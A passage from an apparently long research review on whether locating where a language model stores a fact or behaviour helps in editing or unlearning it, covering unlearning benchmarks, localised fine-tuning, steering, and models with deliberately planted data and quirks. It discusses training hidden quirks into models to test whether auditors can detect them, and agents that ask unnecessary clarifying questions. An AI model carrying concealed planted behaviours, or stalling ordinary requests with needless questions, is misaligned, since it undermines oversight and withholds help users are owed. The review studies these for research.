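3. Make it forget those facts by changing either the same vectors or another random tenth.

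Four unlearning methods, two models and two scores gave 16 comparisons. The true location did better in nine and the random one in seven. No difference was statistically significant (all p > 0.3). Five runs per comparison may have been too few to detect a small advantage, but the differences were also small. Even when the researchers trained the MLP outputs to match those of a model that had never learned the facts, the random vectors did about as well as the true ones.

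This is good evidence that unlearning doesn't have to happen where the knowledge is stored. It doesn't show that the same is true of facts learned in ordinary training. The "true" location here was a random scattering of vectors, and ordinary training might store a fact in a more organised way. A tenth of the value vectors is also a large region, so almost any region of that size may contain a good edit.

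In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) also stored made-up facts in known parts of a model. Their localisation score ranked a part that stored a fact above one that didn't about 98% of the time. Yet editing the part that stored the fact gave the better result for only 17 of 36 facts, no better than chance, while editing a LoRA gave the better result for 35. If there were only two options, the LoRA must have stored about half of the facts and also been the better place to edit for nearly all the others. As with ROME's layers, some parts of a model seem to be good places to edit regardless of what they store.

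### Training only the located parts

Researchers also use a behaviour's location to decide which weights to fine-tune, hoping to change that behaviour without damaging others. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe tried this in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) on AI agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, a user might say "ship the draft addressed to Sam", and the agent asks which draft they mean even though only one is addressed to Sam.

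In each of five models, they found a layer where changing the activation along one direction made the agent act instead of asking in 72% to 100% of new cases. That needed a value beyond the usual one for cases where the agent acts. With the usual value, only 12% to 20% of cases changed in four of the models, and 75% in Phi-4. (Random directions did almost nothing, but the researchers tested them only with the milder setting.)

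They then trained two LoRAs on the same corrections, one limited to a band of layers around that location and one covering every layer. To pass, a LoRA had to cut both the unnecessary questions and the burden on a simulated supervisor by at least half, keep nearly all the useful questions, and leave the model's other abilities almost unchanged.

| Model | Questions removed by steering | Runs passed, located band only | Runs passed, all layers |
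|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 83% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In Qwen, the localised LoRA did clearly better, because training every layer made the model drop too many useful questions. In most of the other runs, training every layer did better. Steering success didn't predict the outcome, since Nemo and Qwen had almost the same steering success rate but different outcomes. Zavattari and colleagues also specified two rules in advance to predict when localised training would pass, one based on the geometry of the model's activations and one on the depth of the location. Both failed on new models, and they decided not to fit a third.

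The failures may be due more to the band's width than to its location. Training three of Gemma's 26 layers was not enough for it to learn the corrections. With 8 to 12 layers trained, Gemma learned never to ask anything, even when a request was ambiguous. It learned when to ask only with 18 layers trained. Qwen's success could also be due to the size of its LoRA, since the localised one had 3.3 million parameters and the full one had 15 million. Training a LoRA on an equally wide band elsewhere would separate the effects of size and location.

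In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its answers to science questions. They trained either all the weights, 800 weight matrices from the arithmetic circuit, or 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP. Training the circuit matrices worked much better than training all the weights, but not substantially better than training the random ones. Most of the benefit seems to have come from training fewer weights.

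Finding the location helped a little more when the model had to forget biological knowledge. The forgetting score was 0.736 with the located matrices, 0.716 with random ones and 0.685 with all the weights. When the model had to forget how to continue a repeated sequence, a skill that depends mostly on attention, the scores were 0.955, 0.952 and 0.873, in the same order.

Chen and colleagues explain this by how circuits change during training. In their experiments, the attention parts of a circuit shifted much more than the MLP parts, so a circuit identified before training would go out of date sooner for skills that rely on attention. One biology task and one copying task are thin evidence for a general rule. But when they used the circuit from an already fine-tuned model to choose which parts of the original model to train, arithmetic results improved substantially. If they are right, a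 list of "truthfulness heads" made before fine-tuning would need to be checked before it is used on the fine-tuned model.

### What predicts a good place to edit

Probe accuracy poorly predicted which single heads Wang and Veitch could edit, and it also seems to poorly predict which layers to steer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that, across three multimodal models, the best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74% of the way through the model, while the best layer for a probe ranged from 29% to 100%.

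Measures that account for the model's output seem to do better. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores how closely a concept lines up with the model's output at each layer. The concept of which continent something belongs to had a peak score of 0.70, and steering raised the target answer's probability by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Concepts about odd and even numbers scored below 0.05 and could hardly be steered. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at the best-scoring layer was more efficient than steering at the middle layer, a common default, for all five kinds of concept tested.

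Qian and colleagues predict the effects of the edit itself. For each group of weights, they use gradients to estimate what a small unlearning step would do, then calculate

score = (predicted forgetting − predicted damage) ÷ (predicted change on unrelated text + a small constant)

Damage here means the larger of two predicted losses, one on knowledge the model should keep and one on other protected behaviour. Choosing weights this way gave better average results than ten other selection methods in 19 of 20 comparisons, although several of the gains were close to zero and the full method could revise the selection during training. The best weights also depended on the training objective. The sets selected for two closely related unlearning objectives shared only about a seventh of their combined weights.

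A score that ranks weights by what changing them would do is useful for choosing an edit, but because it measures only the effects of changes, it can't support a claim about where the model stores a fact.

### When knowing the location helps

A rough location can still narrow the search for where to edit. Causal tracing pointed to the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. Tracing also led Park and Jo to the right general region in diffusion models, but the best layers for editing didn't match it exactly, and they chose the final layers by trying them. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model that handles images and text, layers chosen by tracing beat the last three layers on four of five measures, though the gain was less than half a point on three of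 those four.

Location may matter more when an edit has to survive attempts to undo it. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited what a model had learned about which sports athletes play. Earlier work had divided this task into two stages. Some MLPs look up the sport and add it to the residual stream, and later parts extract it and turn it into an answer. An edit to the later parts can change the answer but leave the right sport inside the model, so a different kind of question might still bring it out.

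Guo and colleagues found the lookup stage by training probes at each layer and seeing where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers, and compared this with training the whole model, parts chosen by their effect on the output (as in causal tracing), and random parts. They trained the same number of parameters in the localised and random edits.

Edits to the lookup MLPs held up best both when the researchers asked about the athletes in multiple-choice form and when they retrained the model on the correct sports for half of the edited athletes to see whether it recovered the other half. Editing parts chosen by their effect on the output often worked no better than training the whole model. Probes suggested that editing the lookup stage had changed more of the information inside the model.

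This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' result, because their main scores measured how much a model had forgotten and retained, not whether it could relearn the facts. An edit in a random region might score well by blocking access to a fact without removing it. Retraining their models on half of the forgotten facts would show whether editing the true location has an advantage that those scores didn't measure.

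## Checking the methods on models whose true locations are known

Two search methods may pick the same heads only because they share a bias. If both favour heads with large outputs, they will agree on many heads whether or not those heads produce the behaviour. Scoring one method against the other's answer therefore measures only how similar the methods are. *LACUNA* avoids this problem by choosing where knowledge will be stored before training the model on it.

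### Writing personal data into chosen weights

The researchers used two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and 1,200 invented people. Each person had details such as an email address, a birth city, a phone number and a driver's licence number.

1. Split the people into six groups.
2. Give each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, with no weight in two groups. (Word vectors, normalisation layers and the last two layers are not eligible.)
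3. Continue training the model on a mixture of ordinary text and text about the invented people. Ordinary text can change any weight, but text about a person can change only the weights of that person's group.
4. Teach the model to answer questions about people by training only the last two layers.
5. Ask unlearning methods to remove details about people in three of the groups and keep details about people in the other three.

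Step 3 works by masking gradients. In its simplest form, the update to weight i is

θ_i → θ_i − η m_i g_i

Here g_i is the gradient, η is the learning rate, and m_i is 1 if the weight belongs to the person's group and 0 if it doesn't.

Each group needed about 5% of the weights, because with 1% or 2% neither model memorised enough. The planting hardly changed the models' scores on general tests. A classifier used to detect the masked training from the weights did little better than guessing. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.485, against 0.438 for guessing.

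### Good answers, wrong weights

The researchers tested three existing unlearning methods. AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME, changes MLP matrices in a few early-to-middle layers. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train. SimNPO makes the unwanted answers less likely without first choosing a location. For comparison, they built an "oracle" method, which is given the locations of the weights the forgotten groups used and changes only those weights. Its simple training objective raises the loss on what the model should forget and lowers it on what the model should keep.

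They measured precision as the chance that a randomly chosen correct weight gets a higher score for change than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a perfect method has a precision of 1 and one no better than chance has 0.5. They scored change in several ways, including its size and whether it reversed the original training, and reported each method's best result. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1B model.

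| Method | Forgotten answers: tokens still right | Kept answers: tokens right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

Across both models and all four kinds of detail, AlphaEdit and MemFlex never scored above 0.501 for precision, and SimNPO never scored above 0.516. Yet SimNPO's answers could look as good as the oracle's, with no sign that it was changing the wrong weights. On phone numbers in the 1B model, SimNPO left 1.7% of the tokens meant to be forgotten still correct, compared with 6.3% for the oracle, and both kept all the tokens they were supposed to keep.

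Other tests did show a difference. In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle lowered them by at most 1.5. The researchers also tried to bring the forgotten details back by training each model on other people's data and then questioning it 200 times about each forgotten person. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many people's email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle for phone and licence numbers.

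The oracle's precision is high by construction, since it can't change any other weights. More usefully, a simple method erased the details so thoroughly when given their location. But the oracle differs from the other methods in its training objective and in how few weights it changes, as well as in where those weights are. *LACUNA* doesn't report the obvious control of applying the same objective to an equally small set of wrong weights. Lee and colleagues made that comparison for facts planted in MLPs and found no significant difference, though they didn't test whether the facts could resurface.

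The other methods' low precision also comes partly from how the researchers planted the data. The forgotten groups' weights make up about 15% of every eligible matrix, so a method that chooses whole modules can't score well, whichever ones it chooses. SimNPO can change each weight by a different amount, but it relies on gradients, which barely distinguish a random scatter of weights from the rest. A weight's gradient depends on the signal entering it and the error coming back, not on whether earlier training changed it. AlphaEdit and MemFlex were no more precise when the researchers counted only the modules those methods could edit, as this explanation would predict.

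Planting memorised material in whole heads would be a fairer test for methods that pick heads. The researchers tried masks made of complete heads and MLP neurons in early trials, and the models memorised about as much as they did with scattered weights. The researchers chose scattered weights to avoid making assumptions about the architecture.

### Searches that found planted neurons and layers

These precision scores describe where unlearning methods make changes, which may differ from the locations a good search would find. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested searches directly. They used 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they randomly picked 1% or 0.1% of the MLP neurons in a fresh copy of a model and trained only those neurons'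 output vectors until the model had memorised the sentence.

The table shows the share of planted neurons that each of five methods found in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model when the method was limited to selecting as many neurons as had been planted.

| Method | How it scores neurons | 1% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete | Learns which few neurons can reproduce the sentence, switching each nearly on or off | 34.3% | 48.5% |
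| Slimming | Does the same, but can leave neurons partly on | 37.0% | 48.3% |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients as activations rise from zero | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| Zero-out | Removes one neuron at a time | 10.6% | 16.5% |
| Activations | Measures the size of each neuron's contribution | 7.8% | 21.6% |
| Random choice | None | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Every method did far better than chance, and the best found planted neurons at about 35 times the chance rate in one case and nearly 500 times in the other. But even the best missed about half or more of the planted neurons. Some of these misses may not be errors, because training can change a neuron without making the sentence depend on it.

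Removing one neuron at a time is the most direct test in the table, but when 1% of neurons were planted, it found only about a tenth of them. Chang and colleagues think hard concrete and slimming did better because they work on many neurons together. This would make sense if the planted neurons could partly take over one another's function, as backup heads do.

They also tested the methods on text that models had memorised in ordinary training, where nobody knows the true location. In a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, removing the 0.5% of neurons chosen by the hard concrete method cut accuracy on the target text by 57.7 percentage points and on other memorised texts by 14.7. Removing random neurons cut accuracy by 0.2 points. The methods ranked in roughly the same order as in the planted test, which is some evidence that success on planted data carries over to naturally memorised text.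 However, *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports that trying to remove memorised natural text damaged a model more than trying to remove artificial sequences planted in its training data.

The way researchers plant information can also favour particular methods. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, made 12-layer models memorise wrong labels while letting training on those labels change only two layers. Swapping in layers from a model trained on the right labels identified the changed layers almost perfectly, as did resetting layers and retraining them. Gradients and probes each ranked one of the two correct layers first just over 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Dankers and Titov warn that swapping and retraining had an advantage because they alter whole layers, as the planting did.

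When they let training on the wrong labels change any layer, the memorisation spread out. In the two cases they examined most closely, undoing it fully required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. A method that reliably finds memorisation planted in two layers may therefore have no such compact location to find in an ordinary model.

### Models built around a known circuit

Other researchers have built models in which they know what each head does. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". In the compiled model, an MLP marks each "x" and an attention head then averages the marks. The location of each step is certain, but the model is very unlike a trained one because most of its weights are zero.

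Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic models by training new transformers to copy compiled ones. They assigned each head in a compiled model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new model, then trained the new model to meet three requirements:

1. It gives the right answers.
2. Swapping an assigned part's activation with its value on another input has the same effect as the equivalent swap in the compiled model.
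3. Swapping the activation of any other part does not change the answer.

Without the third requirement, the assigned heads behaved correctly, but other parts of the model also affected the answers. So training a model to do a job in certain heads doesn't guarantee that it does the job only there. *LACUNA* has no equivalent requirement. Its masks control which weights learn each person's details, but the rest of the model helps to retrieve those details and can adapt around them during training on ordinary text. One could check for this by resetting a group's weights to the values they had before training and seeing how many of the group's details survive.

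Even with all three requirements, the other parts could supply a constant signal. Setting them to zero had an effect, but replacing them with their averages did not, as with Yavuz's "capital-city" neurons.

Gupta and colleagues then compared five ways of finding circuits, scoring how well each separated true connections from false ones. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, did significantly better than a method that learns which parts to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, found no clear difference between them. One gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC. A simpler one did badly, possibly because training had left the models with very small gradients. If so, the ranking partly reflects how the models were trained.

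These models are tiny, with at most four heads per layer, and each performs only one task. They are also hard to make. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to build 30 more in the same way, but 21 of them failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs.

### Planted behaviours depend on how they were planted

A method's success at finding a planted phone number is weak evidence that it could find truthfulness. A phone number is a single item that a model either recalls or doesn't, while truthfulness affects answers on every subject and draws on facts stored throughout the model. Planted habits resemble truthfulness more closely than planted phone numbers do.

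Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, taught small models three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes when discussing food, and mentioning submarines when discussing military topics. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed any given quirk about equally often. They then tried to discover the quirks from the models' activations, using methods such as steering.

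How well this worked depended heavily on how the models were trained. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training data instead of adding them afterwards. They were usually much harder to detect in models that had learned the quirk from another model's answers. The researchers were testing whether the quirk could be identified, not which heads produced it, but a search for heads could easily depend on training in the same way. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend checking not only that a model shows the planted behaviour, but also that it has kept its general abilities and that its outputs and activations still look natural.

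### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how often an edit works at the heads that produce a behaviour and how often it works at other heads. An experiment could do this by combining their methods:

1. Pick 16 heads at random in a 7-billion-parameter model. Teach the model a quirk, such as favouring Italian food, while masking gradients so that examples of the quirk change only those heads. Mix in ordinary text that can change any weight.
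2. Check that the planting worked. Replacing the 16 heads' outputs with their averages should remove the quirk, and doing the same to other heads should not. If other heads matter too, add the third requirement from *InterpBench* to the training.
3. Train an edit at the planted heads to remove the quirk, and train the same kind of edit, with equal tuning, at 20 layer-matched random sets that contain none of the planted heads. Decide beforehand what counts as success, such as removing 90% of the quirk without making other answers worse.
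4. Repeat with different planted heads in 20 copies of the model, which makes 420 edits in all.

The likelihood ratio for a successful edit is then

success rate at planted heads ÷ success rate at random heads

If edits worked at 95% of the planted sets, the ratio would be about 1.2 if they also worked at 80% of the random sets, and 9.5 if they worked at only 10% of them. Repeating the experiment with difference-of-means edits, constant trained vectors and edits that read the whole layer would give a ratio for each type of edit.

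Researchers could use the same models to test the searches. If a probe's top 16 heads were no better than a random choice, they would include only 0.25 planted heads on average.

It may be difficult to fit a behaviour into so few heads. Sixteen heads hold about 0.5% of a typical 7-billion-parameter model's weights, and *LACUNA*'s models failed to memorise enough with 1% or 2% of their weights. But those models had to learn details about hundreds of people, and a preference for Italian food should need far fewer weights.

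In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) targeted an even smaller part of a model, a single dimension of the residual stream. While training a 303-million-parameter model, they masked gradients so that, in the middle layers, learning to predict the word "California" could affect only that dimension. They could then make the model write about California by adding a single number to it. Words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with the dimension, although the researchers had not masked their gradients. Training heads to favour Italian food might likewise give them related behaviours, so the experiment should check what else changes when someone edits them.

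The experiment should also include models that learn the quirk with no mask. A claim that 16 particular heads produce a behaviour can be false because other heads produce it, or because no small set does. Editing random sets of heads in the planted models measures how often edits succeed when other heads are responsible. Editing any 16 heads in a model with a widely spread quirk would measure how often they succeed when no small set is. If edits succeed much more often when the quirk is widely spread, using only the planted models would make a successful edit look like stronger evidence than it is.
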